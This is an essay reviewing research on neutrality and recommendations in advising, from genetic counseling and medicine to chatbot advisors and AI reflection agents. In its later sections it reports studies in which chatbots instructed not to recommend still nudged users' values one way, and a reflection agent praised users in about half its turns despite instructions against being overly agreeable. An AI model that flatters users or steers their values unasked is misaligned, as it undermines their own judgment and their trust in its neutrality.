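Genetic counselors have made neutrality a professional rule. They tell expectant parents, for example, what a prenatal test can detect, and the parents may then have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* (Eichinger, Elger and colleagues, 2024) traces this rule of "nondirectiveness" to the United States in the late 1960s, when counselors wanted to break with paternalistic medicine and with eugenics, the earlier movement to control who had children. Growing recognition of women's reproductive rights also contributed.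 German and Swiss law still requires nondirective counseling for prenatal tests and for tests that predict a disease before symptoms appear.

According to *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name* (Chańska and Grunt-Mejer, 2022), the rule requires a counselor both to give accurate, full and unbiased information and to build an empathic relationship in which the counselor helps people work toward their own decision.

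Counselors have found it hard to remain nondirective. Michie and colleagues (1997) studied transcripts of recorded sessions and found that counselors sometimes gave advice and evaluations.

Eichinger and colleagues interviewed 20 medical geneticists who work under the same legal rule and found that they disagreed even about what it means. Some thought it meant giving neutral information and leaving the decision entirely to the family. Others challenged parents to think through the consequences, or gave their own opinion to anyone who asked. One gave parents an opinion straight away, reasoning that most would guess at it anyway and that stating it made it possible to put it in context. Another thought it acceptable to help people find "the right way", as long as doctors offered tests rather than ordering them. One dropped the rule when an abortion seemed ethically unjustified, which is when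 a patient may most need protection from the doctor's values. The sample is small, and fewer than half of the geneticists contacted agreed to take part.

Critics say that full neutrality is impossible because counselors reveal their opinions through their expressions and choice of words, and because any way of stating a risk conveys values. For example, a counselor can tell parents that they have a 1 in 20 chance of having a child with a disability or a 95% chance of having a child without one. Critics also say that genetics has changed, since doctors can increasingly use a genetic result to choose a treatment. Eichinger and colleagues think doctors should make recommendations in such cases, as other doctors do. They would keep nondirectiveness for the most value-laden choices in the field, which are decisions about reproduction and about tests that predict a disease when no treatment would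 help before symptoms begin.

*Applying and assessing the PEERS model on genetic counseling training in China* illustrates both sides of the dispute. Trainees felt they needed guidance when they played patients but were reluctant to give any when they played professionals. One participant said that in real sessions they sometimes advise parents outright against raising a child with Down syndrome, because families get so little support. Parents need to know about the lack of support, but a doctor who then asks why they would want to raise such a child is doing what the rule was meant to prevent.

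### When patients feel abandoned

Patients may also dislike neutrality. In *Reconsidering patient-centred care*, the sociologist Pilnick (2023) draws on health care conversations recorded over 25 years, in places where staff were committed to putting patients in control. She found that staff sometimes treated a medical decision as a private matter that depended on how the patient felt or how much she worried. Patients then tried to get advice indirectly, with questions such as "What do most people do?" Pilnick argues that leaving patients to decide in this way preserves their autonomy but can make them feel abandoned.

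Pilnick distinguishes expertise, the right to knowledge in some area, from authority, the right to decide what should happen on the basis of that knowledge. She argues that reformers were right to challenge doctors' authority, but that in doing so they also discouraged doctors from sharing what they know. Patients go to a doctor largely because they need that knowledge or help in applying it.

This is a persuasive criticism of advisors who say too little, though Pilnick doesn't say how often patients felt abandoned or whether they made worse choices as a result. It is a weaker objection to neutrality itself. A neutral doctor can answer "What do most people do?" with facts, including how those patients later felt about their choice. "What would you do in my situation?", another of Pilnick's examples, is harder because an honest answer depends on the doctor's values, and a doctor who refuses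 to answer may seem not to care. A doctor who wants to stay neutral could at least explain the refusal and offer to go through the decision with the patient, though this takes more time than handing over a leaflet.

### When a chatbot must not recommend

Software has no facial expressions that could reveal an opinion, and its developers can instruct it not to make recommendations. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether such an instruction is enough to keep a chatbot from influencing people's values.

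They gave each of 200 American adults three real dilemmas from Reddit, one at a time. One was about a job offer almost the same as Ruth's. In another, a young man with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old who paid half the rent and cared for a disabled sibling had signed a lease two hours away. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the person and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

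Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 people discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and never to recommend an action, argue for a value or settle the question. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

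The researchers scored "personal focus" by averaging each person's ratings, from 1 to 6, of seven statements about independence, pleasure, achievement and power, then subtracting their average for ten statements about security, tradition and care for others. Someone who averages 3.9 on the personal statements and 4.3 on the social ones scores −0.4, which is about what people scored at the start.

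Personal focus rose 0.43 points more after a conversation with ChatGPT than after reading the fixed text, 0.38 more with Claude and 0.31 more with Gemini. Researchers compare such effects across studies by dividing them by the spread of the starting scores, which here gives 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37, or small to medium effects. These are about as large as the effects of exercises that psychologists design to change people's values. By the third dilemma, the chatbot groups no longer differed from the group that read the text.

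Most of the shift came from higher ratings for achievement and power. People did not report caring much less about others. They liked all three chatbots, but how much they liked a chatbot didn't predict how far their values moved, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an advisor is neutral.

The cause of the shift is less clear. People who talked to a chatbot spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than those who read the text, and they had to put their thoughts into words. The chatbots could also bring up considerations that the text left out. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models reflect the individualism of rich Western countries, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. No participants talked the dilemma through with another person, so a sensible friend might have had the same effect.

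The study also doesn't show that the chatbots changed which option anyone recommended, because the researchers didn't score that. They compared the wording of the advice and found that people reused words and ideas from their own conversation. The shift wasn't necessarily for the worse, since a person torn between a job and a partner may need reminding that her own ambitions count. But the models gave that reminder without being asked, and all three pushed in the same direction.

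The participants were advising strangers, and the effect may be larger or smaller when people face the dilemma themselves. The shift was gone by the next task. If it also occurs in people's own decisions, it would matter most for a reply Ruth sent to the employer while the chat was still open, and she would lose little by waiting until the next morning.

### Meeting your future selves

*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied people's own decisions and varied which options the AI presented. The participants were 192 Americans aged 18 to 28, each undecided between two options, such as law school and medical school. The system aged each participant's photograph by 30 years, cloned their voice, and used a version of Claude to play an older self who had taken one of the options. Participants talked to these future selves for about seven to ten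 minutes in total.

Some participants met one future self, and others met one for each of their two options. A third group met both of these and a third future self, who had taken an option the system made up from their goals. For example, someone choosing between medicine and engineering might also meet a professor of bioengineering. A control group thought about the decision in their usual way.

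| Future selves | Outcome | With future selves | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A only | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| Option B only | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| Both A and B | Switched either way | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| A, B and a new option C | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.019 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the future selves had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Neither result meets that standard, although the paper's summary says that a single future self "significantly" moved people toward its option. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so each gap comes to about four people. This study is weak evidence that a one-sided presentation is persuasive, though such an effect would hardly be surprising.

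The balanced version had a clearer effect than either one-sided version. People who met both future selves switched in both directions, so the presentation was even-handed but still changed their preferences. Whether this helped them is unknown. They may have thought more carefully or been swayed by whichever older self was more charming. Every future self described a life that had turned out well, so even the balanced version didn't show people how either choice could go badly. Changes in decisional conflict and sense of agency didn't differ significantly between the groups, and the researchers asked only what people intended to do.

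The third option shows how much people's choices depend on which options they are given. Eight of the 40 people who met the extra future self chose a new option, compared with one of the 37 in the control group. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody had suggested a new option to the control group, but ordinary advice also varies in which options it mentions. Even with a balanced account of accepting and declining, Ruth may not think of asking to work remotely unless her advisor mentions it, and she may well choose it if the advisor does. Either list affects her choice, so neither is neutral in that sense, but the longer one gives her more to choose from.

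### What a neutral advisor can still promise

An advisor can't promise to have no influence, but it can promise a balance that other people can check. A balanced presentation includes the important points on each side, though not necessarily at equal length, which would mislead Ruth if the evidence were lopsided. People who haven't made up their minds can read it and say whether it seems slanted. Developers can reverse the order of the options for half of the users and see whether the order affects their choices. They can also measure many users' values before and after a conversation, as Rahman and colleagues did. If most users' values shift the same way, that doesn't prove bias, but the developers should find out why.

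The advisor can also be open about framing. It could tell Ruth that it started with the salary because she did, and that it knows nothing about her partner's prospects in the new city. Such disclosures may have little effect by themselves. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which warnings failed to stop a biased writing assistant from shifting people's attitudes. Showing a patient both the survival and the death figures is probably more effective than warning her that the wording might sway her.

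Finally, the advisor can avoid having a hidden aim. If the employer were paying the advisor to recruit Ruth, she would have reason to distrust even a balanced list, because the advisor could still favor the job each time it chose what to bring up next. A sincere wish for her to go or stay can have the same effect. An advisor with such a wish should tell her, much as the geneticist gave parents an opinion at the start because they would have guessed at one anyway.

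## What does a recommendation do to a decision?

An advisor who has an opinion about Ruth's job offer could tell her what it is. In *Physician Recommendations and Patient Autonomy* (1996), the physicians Timothy Quill and Howard Brody defend doctors who do this. They criticize what they call "independent choice", in which a doctor sets out the options and the odds but withholds a recommendation for fear of swaying the patient. They think this confuses autonomy with independence. A patient who decides without her doctor's experience is more independent but no better able to run her own life, because she has less to go on.

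Quill and Brody call their alternative "enhanced autonomy". Doctor and patient exchange views, the doctor openly recommends an option and argues for it if they disagree, and the patient makes the final decision. The doctor should ask about the patient's general goals before discussing particular treatments, so that the recommendation takes account of them. Like the Emanuels' interpretive doctor, this doctor starts from what the patient cares about, but may also try to change her mind, as their deliberative doctor does.

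The philosopher Julian Savulescu had gone further a year earlier, in *Rational non-interventional paternalism* (1995). He argues that doctors should judge what is best for a patient, all things considered, and then argue for it. Practicing medicine already involves value judgments, and patients sometimes make choices that don't express what they care about or that rest on a mistake about what is worth having. A doctor who only provides facts doesn't challenge those choices. Savulescu calls his view "non-interventional" because the doctor may argue for a treatment but may not impose it. So despite its name, the view isn't paternalism as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it.

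One objection is that doctor and patient are not equals. The doctor knows more, has more status and controls access to treatment, while the patient may be ill and frightened. When the doctor says "I'd recommend surgery", the patient may not hear it as an opinion she can turn down.

Quill and Brody reply that a doctor who makes no open recommendation still has this power, because the doctor chooses which options to mention and how warmly to describe them. A patient can also question an open recommendation more easily than a hidden one. Savulescu's reply distinguishes arguing from imposing. Reasoning with someone treats her as a person who can reason, and she can answer back.

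Both replies depend partly on how people respond to advice. Quill and Brody are right that silence doesn't remove a doctor's influence, but an open recommendation could still influence patients more. Disclosing a bias also may not help patients discount it. University of Utah Health (2016) describes research on surgeons who told men with prostate cancer that surgeons tend to favor surgery. The admission made patients trust them more. Angela Fagerlin, one of the researchers, believed that the surgeons meant to help patients make informed decisions, but said that doctors should think such disclosures through. Savulescu's reply works only if patients consider the argument as well as who is making it.

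### How far a doctor's advice moves people

*The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions* (Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues, 2002) reports an early experiment on whether a doctor's recommendation could lead people to choose a plainly worse treatment. The researchers gave 102 volunteers imaginary medical choices in which one treatment was obviously better for their health. The doctor recommended that treatment in some scenarios, advised against it in others, and made no recommendation in the rest. The advice significantly affected what people chose, and bad advice led them away from the treatment they would otherwise have picked.

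That can be sensible. A patient whose doctor advises against the obvious choice might reasonably suspect that the doctor knows something she doesn't. This explanation is weaker for a value-laden choice, where a doctor who has fully described both options has no more facts to offer.

In *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues (2020) asked 201 people in Germany, nearly all of them students, to imagine they had torn a knee ligament. For most people with this injury, surgery and physiotherapy work about equally well. The participants read about both treatments, said which they preferred, and then watched a video in which a doctor explained the options and recommended one. The doctor also said that the choice should depend entirely on their own preferences.

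The recommendation still had a large effect. Participants rated their preference from 1 for surgery to 7 for physiotherapy. The two groups started with similar preferences, but afterwards those who heard a recommendation for surgery averaged 3.5 and those who heard one for physiotherapy averaged 5.6. About 30% named the recommendation as the most important reason for their choice, and 38% named the information from the consultation. The doctor's gender made no difference.

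Participants who had heard surgery recommended also came to see it as more beneficial and more pleasant than the others did, and the same happened with physiotherapy. A recommendation can therefore change both attitude and choice, so a match between them is even weaker evidence of a good decision.

The recommendation also affected how people felt about deciding. Meinhardt and colleagues used questions from the Decisional Conflict Scale to measure certainty and satisfaction. Both rose more when the doctor recommended the treatment the person already favored than when the doctor recommended the other one. So an advisor could get good scores on that scale by finding out what people were leaning toward and recommending it, whether or not those people had thought the decision through.

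People who are ill also give way to recommendations, not just healthy students who watch a video and have little at stake. In another experiment, 102 hospital patients with schizophrenia and 101 with multiple sclerosis imagined choosing between two drugs. Each stated a preference and was then told that a doctor recommended the other drug. About 48% of the patients with schizophrenia and 26% of those with multiple sclerosis switched. In both groups, those who followed the advice were less satisfied with their decision than those who didn't. The experiment had no group without advice, so some patients might have switched anyway. But the lower satisfaction suggests that many went along with the doctor without being persuaded.

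Real treatment decisions show a similar pattern. MDedge, a medical news site, reports on men with prostate cancer who had to choose between treatment and surveillance (regular checks, with treatment only if the cancer progresses). Of 118 men who wanted only surveillance before they saw the doctor, 54% got it. Of 119 men with no stated preference, 46% had treatment, so presumably 54% also had surveillance. Peter Ubel, a physician who worked on the research, said that patients' earlier preferences "had no influence on what treatment they got", but that the doctor's recommendation had a strong influence.

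Some of those men may have learned something at the appointment that gave them a good reason to change their minds. But Meinhardt and colleagues describe research by Scherr and colleagues, probably on the same patients, in which the doctors' recommendations depended mainly on a man's age and biopsy results, and not on his attitudes. That omission is serious when the choice is between living with a cancer and living with the side effects of treating it. These doctors recommended something openly, as Quill and Brody wanted, but they seem to have skipped the step of asking what the patient was hoping for.

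Fierce Healthcare describes German research that tested the advice to wait until a patient has made up her mind before recommending anything, and found that even a late recommendation changed people's minds. Waiting still has the advantage that doctor and patient both know what she wanted beforehand, so they can at least notice if she changes her mind and talk about why.

Making a recommendation can also change what the doctor favors. In an experiment in which 698 doctors read a scenario about bird flu, 62.9% of those choosing for themselves took the option with the higher death rate, which avoided serious side effects, but only 48.5% of those advising a patient recommended it. Perhaps the doctors put more weight on survival when they felt responsible for someone else. A doctor can therefore honestly give different answers to "What would you do?" and "What do you recommend?", and a patient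 who asks one may assume she has heard the answer to the other.

### Who wants to be told

A recommendation that changes someone's choice may still be welcome. In *Are Physicians' Recommendations to Limit Life Support Beneficial or Burdensome?*, White, Evans and colleagues (2009) showed two videos to 169 people making decisions for a critically ill relative. In both, a doctor and a patient's family discussed whether to limit life support. The videos differed only in whether the doctor made a recommendation. Of the viewers, 56% preferred the video with a recommendation, 42% preferred the one without, and the rest found both acceptable.

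Their reasons also differed. Some thought giving an opinion was part of a doctor's job and would help the family live with the decision. Others thought a doctor shouldn't give an opinion on whether someone should die, or feared that disagreement would spoil their relationship with the doctor. A hospital that told all its doctors to make recommendations, or told them all not to, would therefore displease a large share of families. The study asked people which approach they preferred after watching actors, so it can't show which would have left them better off.

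In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) drew on interviews with American and French parents whose newborns had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents had made the decision themselves, while in France the doctors had made it. The American parents were more distressed and tended to see themselves as the cause of what had happened.

The two countries differ in many ways besides who makes this decision, so the researchers also ran experiments in which people imagined being in the parents' place. Those who imagined making the choice felt worse than those who imagined that a doctor had made the same one, but they were still reluctant to give the choice up.

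A recommendation may help with this, because the parents keep the final say but can tell themselves later that they did what an experienced doctor advised. That would benefit them even if the recommendation didn't change their choice. This comfort would matter much less for Ruth's job offer, which is hard but not tragic. It also depends partly on whether the parents believe the doctor knew better, which is more plausible about a baby's chances of recovery than about whether a short life with severe disability is worth living.

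### Twenty minutes with a chatbot

Most people who ask an AI for advice can close the window and ignore it. They aren't in a hospital bed, and they don't have to worry about offending anyone. If a doctor's recommendation influenced patients mainly because of the doctor's power over them, an AI's recommendation should have much less influence.

Luettgau and colleagues measured how often people follow a chatbot's advice in a study of 2,302 UK adults. Each person talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer ones have surpassed. Most discussed a problem with their own health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies.

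Nobody checked whether people had actually followed the chatbot's advice, and most said they had even when it was about hobbies. So a large part of the 75.6% probably reflects how willing people are to try a suggestion, or to tell researchers that they did. The 16-point gap between the two figures is better evidence that people take advice about personal problems seriously.

People were most likely to follow advice on health (73%, compared with 65% for careers). When the chatbot had background information about the person, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. People also followed advice more often when it surprised them, which is some evidence that they weren't just seeking approval for what they had already planned. But they also followed it more often when the chatbot flattered them. The researchers didn't control how surprising or flattering the advice was, so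 these two links may have other causes.

People didn't become much more careful when more was at stake, which worried the researchers most. Participants followed more than 60% of the advice that software had rated as consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming, about the same rate as for minor suggestions. Among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice. But most of the problems were fairly minor, and the study can't show how many people would leave a marriage or refuse chemotherapy because a chatbot suggested it.

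Following the advice did not noticeably improve people's lives. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups felt the same. People who had followed the advice felt better than people who hadn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something both take advice and feel better. At the follow-up, people given personalized advice felt a little better than those given advice without the background information, but no better than those who had discussed hobbies.

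The study shows that the share of people who follow an advisor is a poor measure of how much the advisor helps them. 75.6% acted on the advice, but without any measurable gain in well-being over talking about gardening or football. A developer could easily mistake that percentage for a sign of success, because people don't usually act on advice they think is useless. Well-being isn't the only reason to take advice, and someone may be right to have an awkward talk with her sister even if she feels no better three weeks later. The study also doesn't show that the advice was bad, and it found that only about one message in a thousand might be harmful.

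### Do people weigh the reasons?

Savulescu's defense of recommending works only if the doctor persuades people with reasons. A recommendation helps people think when those reasons change their minds, but it replaces their thinking when they simply adopt the option the doctor favors. Researchers have most directly tested whether people respond to the reasons or only to the recommendation by studying AI advice on moral dilemmas, which resemble value-laden choices because facts don't settle either.

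The early work used the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. In 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found that the first version of ChatGPT sometimes recommended the sacrifice and sometimes advised against it. People who read one of these answers still moved toward it, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence on them. That model is now only of historical interest, but the result led to further research into why people follow chatbots' advice.

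In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave participants everyday problems. In one, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then learns he could get $300 for it online. Participants marked what he should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

In the first study, 189 people in the UK read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all of it, but half the participants believed it came from a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the chatbot but were no more influenced by him. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 participants in 12 countries, similarly found that people trusted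 human moral advisors more than AI, yet tended to move their own judgments toward the AI's advice.

The second study made the AI look incompetent to some of its 490 participants. They all began by asking a chatbot for advice on problems of their choice, but for some of them, the researchers had instructed it to be useless. When asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. People rated this version very poorly, but when it then gave them a sensible-sounding recommendation about the laptop or a used car, it influenced them about as much as the good version did.

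That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people defer to an advisor because they trust it. They may have ignored the source and judged the argument, as one would hope. The third study tested this by varying the argument. All 663 participants received a recommendation to take the selfish option. Some also got plausible reasons, some got only a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and some got absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold for $200.

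People who got advice without reasons moved about 7 points toward the selfish option. The paper's averages imply that people who got plausible reasons moved about 10, but that difference was not statistically significant. People who got absurd reasons moved 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and follow it if nothing looks wrong. They think this is reasonable for computer code or a routine email but bad for moral advice, because people who defer on moral questions don't develop their own understanding.

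Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, reached a similar result with the trolley problem. Adding an argument to the advice made it no more persuasive, whether people thought it came from ChatGPT or from a human moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers people an easy way to escape a dilemma. If so, the argument doesn't matter because people just want the dilemma to be over.

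These experiments probably understate how much reasons can influence a decision. The reason to sell a laptop to the higher bidder is the extra $100, which everybody can already see. The plausible reasons weren't very impressive, either. In the first study, people rated the quality of the selfish advice 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the generous advice. An argument that told people something new might have moved them more than a bare recommendation did. Ruth, for example, might not have considered that her partner's employer has an office in the new city.

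An experiment by a Russian research group did find that reasons mattered. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s studies, in which people gave plainly wrong answers about the length of a line because everyone before them had done so. The new study had 165 participants and used 18 trolley-style dilemmas. Some participants answered after hearing other people on a video call, including six actors who all gave the same unpopular answer. Others heard that answer from what they believed was an AI, which was actually a set of recordings in a robotic voice. Some of this second group also heard a sentence or two of philosophical justification.

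The score for each group measured distance from a reference answer, with lower scores meaning more conformity. Scores were 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers. By this measure, adding reasons made the AI almost as influential as a group of people. This interpretation is somewhat uncertain because the paper says the reference answers came from people who had faced no pressure, so a low score would seem to indicate independence rather than conformity.

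If the result holds, it may not contradict Landes and colleagues. The recorded answers went against what most participants thought was right, and an odd answer looks like a mistake when no explanation comes with it. A short justification that mentions "the principle of double effect" may be enough to make it seem respectable. With the laptop, the bare recommendation already seemed respectable, so adding reasons made less difference. In both cases, people may be using reasons mainly as a sign that the advice is sound, without thinking them through. Venerina and colleagues gave only a sentence or two of reasons, so participants had little to think through.

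So reasons protect people less than Savulescu's argument requires. They do give a person something to check, and people who saw the absurd reasons rejected the advice. If an advisor tells Ruth to take the job because her partner can easily make new friends, she knows that this is false and can discount the advice. Without the reason, she couldn't tell what the advice was based on. But people have to notice the error, and a wrong survival rate or a subtle assumption about what matters in life is much easier to miss than a sentient laptop.

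### An advisor that sometimes keeps quiet

A friend who rarely gives advice may be more persuasive when she does. Developers can build AI systems that also withhold advice at times, for example when the systems' confidence is low. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions. One group got advice from an AI on every decision, while the other got advice on only some and the AI told them this. The researchers chose at random when the AI would give no advice, so the advice was equally good in both groups.

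When the AI was sometimes silent, people who considered themselves good with money accepted more of the advice they did get, while those who didn't tended to accept less. The researchers think confident people get tired of repeatedly comparing an AI's opinion with their own. With constant advice, they accepted less of it as the experiment went on, and occasional silence reduced that decline. Less confident people had been relying on the advice, so without it they had to make a hard decision while also wondering why the AI hadn't given any.

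The advice on these decisions was objectively appropriate, so accepting more of it was usually an improvement. A value-laden choice may have no objective standard. An AI that said nothing about whether Ruth should move but gave firm advice on her pension might gain influence over her pension decision, which is probably fine if it is competent on pensions. The same effect would be worrying if the AI said nothing about the facts and then gave advice on her relationship. The experiment also suggests that a refusal to recommend will be hardest on people who feel least able to decide, which is roughly what Pilnick found among patients whose doctors left the decision to them.

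### Agreeing with the reasons but not the advice

People may also care whether they share an advisor's reasons, apart from whether those reasons persuade them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* surveyed 121 people in the US and the UK about their values and used the answers to give each person three AI advisors. All three made confident recommendations on eight everyday dilemmas. One was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a presentation for work. Someone who valued caring for others above achievement would have seen the following advice.

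| What the advisor shared with the person | Advice about the party | Share of choices, all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go, because being there shows Maya that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go, because it shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home, because caring for Maya also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

Participants said which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. The most popular one used their own values to argue for the option those values seemed to count against. This is encouraging because it suggests that people don't only want to hear that they are right. The researchers suggest that people may look for an alternative they hadn't considered, as long as it addresses what they care about.

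A less flattering explanation is that the third advisor helped people justify what they already wanted to do. The researchers never asked people which option they preferred. They inferred it from the questionnaire, assuming that someone who rates caring for others above achievement would want to go to the party. Many kind people would rather stay home, and the third advisor gave them a caring reason to do so. An advisor that tells Ruth she can take the money for her partner's sake may be broadening her view or giving her an excuse, and her choice of advisor doesn't show which.

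The study also left out a fourth advisor, one that recommended the other option for reasons the person didn't share. This advisor would be closest to the Emanuels' deliberative doctor, who argues that the patient should care about something else. The third advisor shared people's view of what matters and disagreed only about what to do, so its popularity isn't evidence for the deliberative role. It gives more support to an interpretive advisor who is willing to say, "Given what you've told me, I think you're leaning the wrong way."

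Preferences changed when participants considered using the same advisors for new tasks, such as answering a hurtful message or screening job candidates. The advisor that shared only the participants' reasons lost its lead, and no clear favorite replaced it. It makes sense to want more agreement from someone who will act for you than from someone you only consult. But the change may have other causes, because the tasks also differed and participants chose without seeing what the advisors would say about them.

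For these tasks, participants could also refuse all three advisors, and did so in 12% of cases when the AI would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. The comparison between advising and acting is cleaner because both used the same six tasks. Many participants refused to hand over the decision even when one of the advisors was built to match their values on both counts.

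People with stronger values refused the advisors' help more often. Among the third of participants whose values were most lopsided, 41% wouldn't let any advisor draft a message, compared with 16% of the third whose values were most balanced. The shares who refused to ask for advice at all were 17% and 5%. All these choices were hypothetical, and the researchers looked for this pattern only after planning the main tests. If the pattern is real, the people most willing to take an AI's recommendation are those whose own values least clearly favor one option. They may have the most to gain from good advice, and a recommendation is also most likely to determine their decision.

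## Does guided reflection with an AI help people decide?

Some designers build AI systems that mainly ask questions, partly so that people like Ruth have no recommendation to defer to. *Thinking Assistants* (2023) compares such systems to the experts and colleagues who help people explore career choices without deciding for them. Its assistant, Gradschool.chat, helped students and junior researchers choose research directions. It aimed more to develop the interests they already had than to teach them.

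Many people want a verdict from AI rather than guided reflection. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) classified about 68,000 public prompts and 140,000 donated by 52 people. Between 2023 and 2026, users increasingly asked AI to make personal judgments and decisions for them, or to write their personal messages. The donors underestimated how often they did this, and many were unhappy about it after seeing the figures. Cheng and colleagues would prefer AI to lay out competing considerations and leave the judgment to the user.

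Research on coin tosses makes the contrast between asking and recommending less sharp. When people toss a coin to settle a choice, their reaction to the result tends to show what they already wanted. A recommendation could do the same for Ruth if she reads "take it" and feels disappointed. But the recommendation would also come with three confident paragraphs of reasons, and reading them could easily lead her to dismiss her disappointment.

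### How a session works

A full session of guided reflection has five steps, though many systems leave some out.

| Step | What the AI might say to Ruth | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Draw out the options | "What could you do besides accepting or declining?" | To stop her treating an open choice as a yes-or-no question |
| Ask what matters | "What would you miss most if you left?" | To bring out values she hasn't yet put into words |
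| Reflect her answers back | "You've mentioned his friends three times and the salary once. Is that the right balance?" | To let her correct a misunderstanding or notice a pattern |
| Challenge | "You plan to visit every weekend. Did that work when you lived apart before?" | To test something she has taken for granted |
| Ask for a decision | "Which would you choose today?" | To turn the thinking into something she can act on |

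Designers disagree about how active the AI should be. In *Reflective Agency*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that insights should come from the user, and that if the AI summarizes too early, it can settle what an experience meant before the user has worked it out. This risk arises whenever the AI reflects the user's answers back.

*Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses its next question partly by scoring the user's thoughts. The user first writes these down without help. The software then sorts them into internal thoughts (feelings and values), external ones (facts, constraints and other people) and experiential ones (what happened before). Each thought gets one point, plus one for every supporting detail.

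Suppose Ruth gives two reasons why the work excites her and one reason why she would regret saying no, then mentions that the rent is higher without giving details. Her internal thoughts score 3 + 2 = 5, her external thoughts score 1 and her experiential thoughts score 0. The system then chooses, partly at random, whether to broaden her thinking or deepen it. To broaden it, the system would ask about her experience, such as what she learned from an earlier move. To deepen it, the system would ask her to say more about the rent. It asks one question at a time, adds no opinions and refuses to give advice, so it leaves out the last two steps in the table.

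Tarvirdians and colleagues tested this system on 128 people facing a big decision, such as whether to have a child or end a relationship. Half of them used it. The other half used the same language model with written instructions to help people draw on "head, heart, and gut", but without the scoring. In the scored group, 72% agreed that the questions had helped them do so, compared with 44% of the others. The version without scoring pushed people toward analytical language, even those who had begun by writing mostly about their feelings. So questions can steer people's thinking without any recommendation, as the chatbots did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

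The experiment is useful for designing questions but can't show whether answering them helps anyone decide. Nobody measured what the participants chose or how they later felt about their choice. The typical participant had also rated the decision 4 out of 5 for clarity before starting. Ten people complained that the system only asked questions or said they had expected advice.

### An agent or a journal

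Researchers can only tell whether the conversation itself helps by comparing it with the same questions on a page. Soh and colleagues made this comparison in a randomized trial, which *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) describes and examines in detail. The trial ran first with 165 American students and then with a national sample of 277 young adults, of whom 224 finished.

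On four days, participants chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy for it, planned three steps, and imagined their future selves. Some did this in conversation with a GPT-4o agent. The rest answered nearly identical questions in an online journal and wrote their own summaries. Daily surveys suggested that both versions helped, although the trial had no comparison group that skipped the reflection.

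By the end, people in the national sample who used the agent were slightly less settled than those who kept the journal.

| Outcome | Agent compared with journal (standardized effect) |
|---|---|
| Exploring their commitments in depth | −0.08 |
| Identifying with their commitments | −0.07 |
| Committing to a career | −0.07 |
| Making commitments in general | −0.05 |
| Sense of purpose and meaning | −0.08 |
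| Career doubt | +0.04 |
| Career flexibility | +0.06 |
| Exploring a broad range of careers, one month later | +0.13 |

These effects are very small. Only the one for broad exploration reaches a standardized effect of 0.10, which researchers often call small. Nobody could tell from one person's scores whether she had used the agent or the journal. In the student sample, which was smaller, the differences were not statistically significant.

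The result is still a problem for anyone building such agents, because a journal form costs almost nothing to run and an agent needs to do better than the form to be worth building. Earlier studies mostly found that people felt engaged and thought the conversations deepened their reflection, but few had a comparison group.

### What the agent did

Nepal and colleagues examined all 17,930 conversation turns by the agent and the users. Two people coded a sample of 200 turns. Language models, which agreed well with the two coders on most categories, coded the rest.

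In the national study, Soh and colleagues told the agent not to be "overly agreeable", but it praised people in 51.7% of its turns. Some of this praise was only an opening "Great", and praise with real content appeared in about a third of turns. The agent praised people about half the time whether they were exploring options, describing a bad day or typing a few words.

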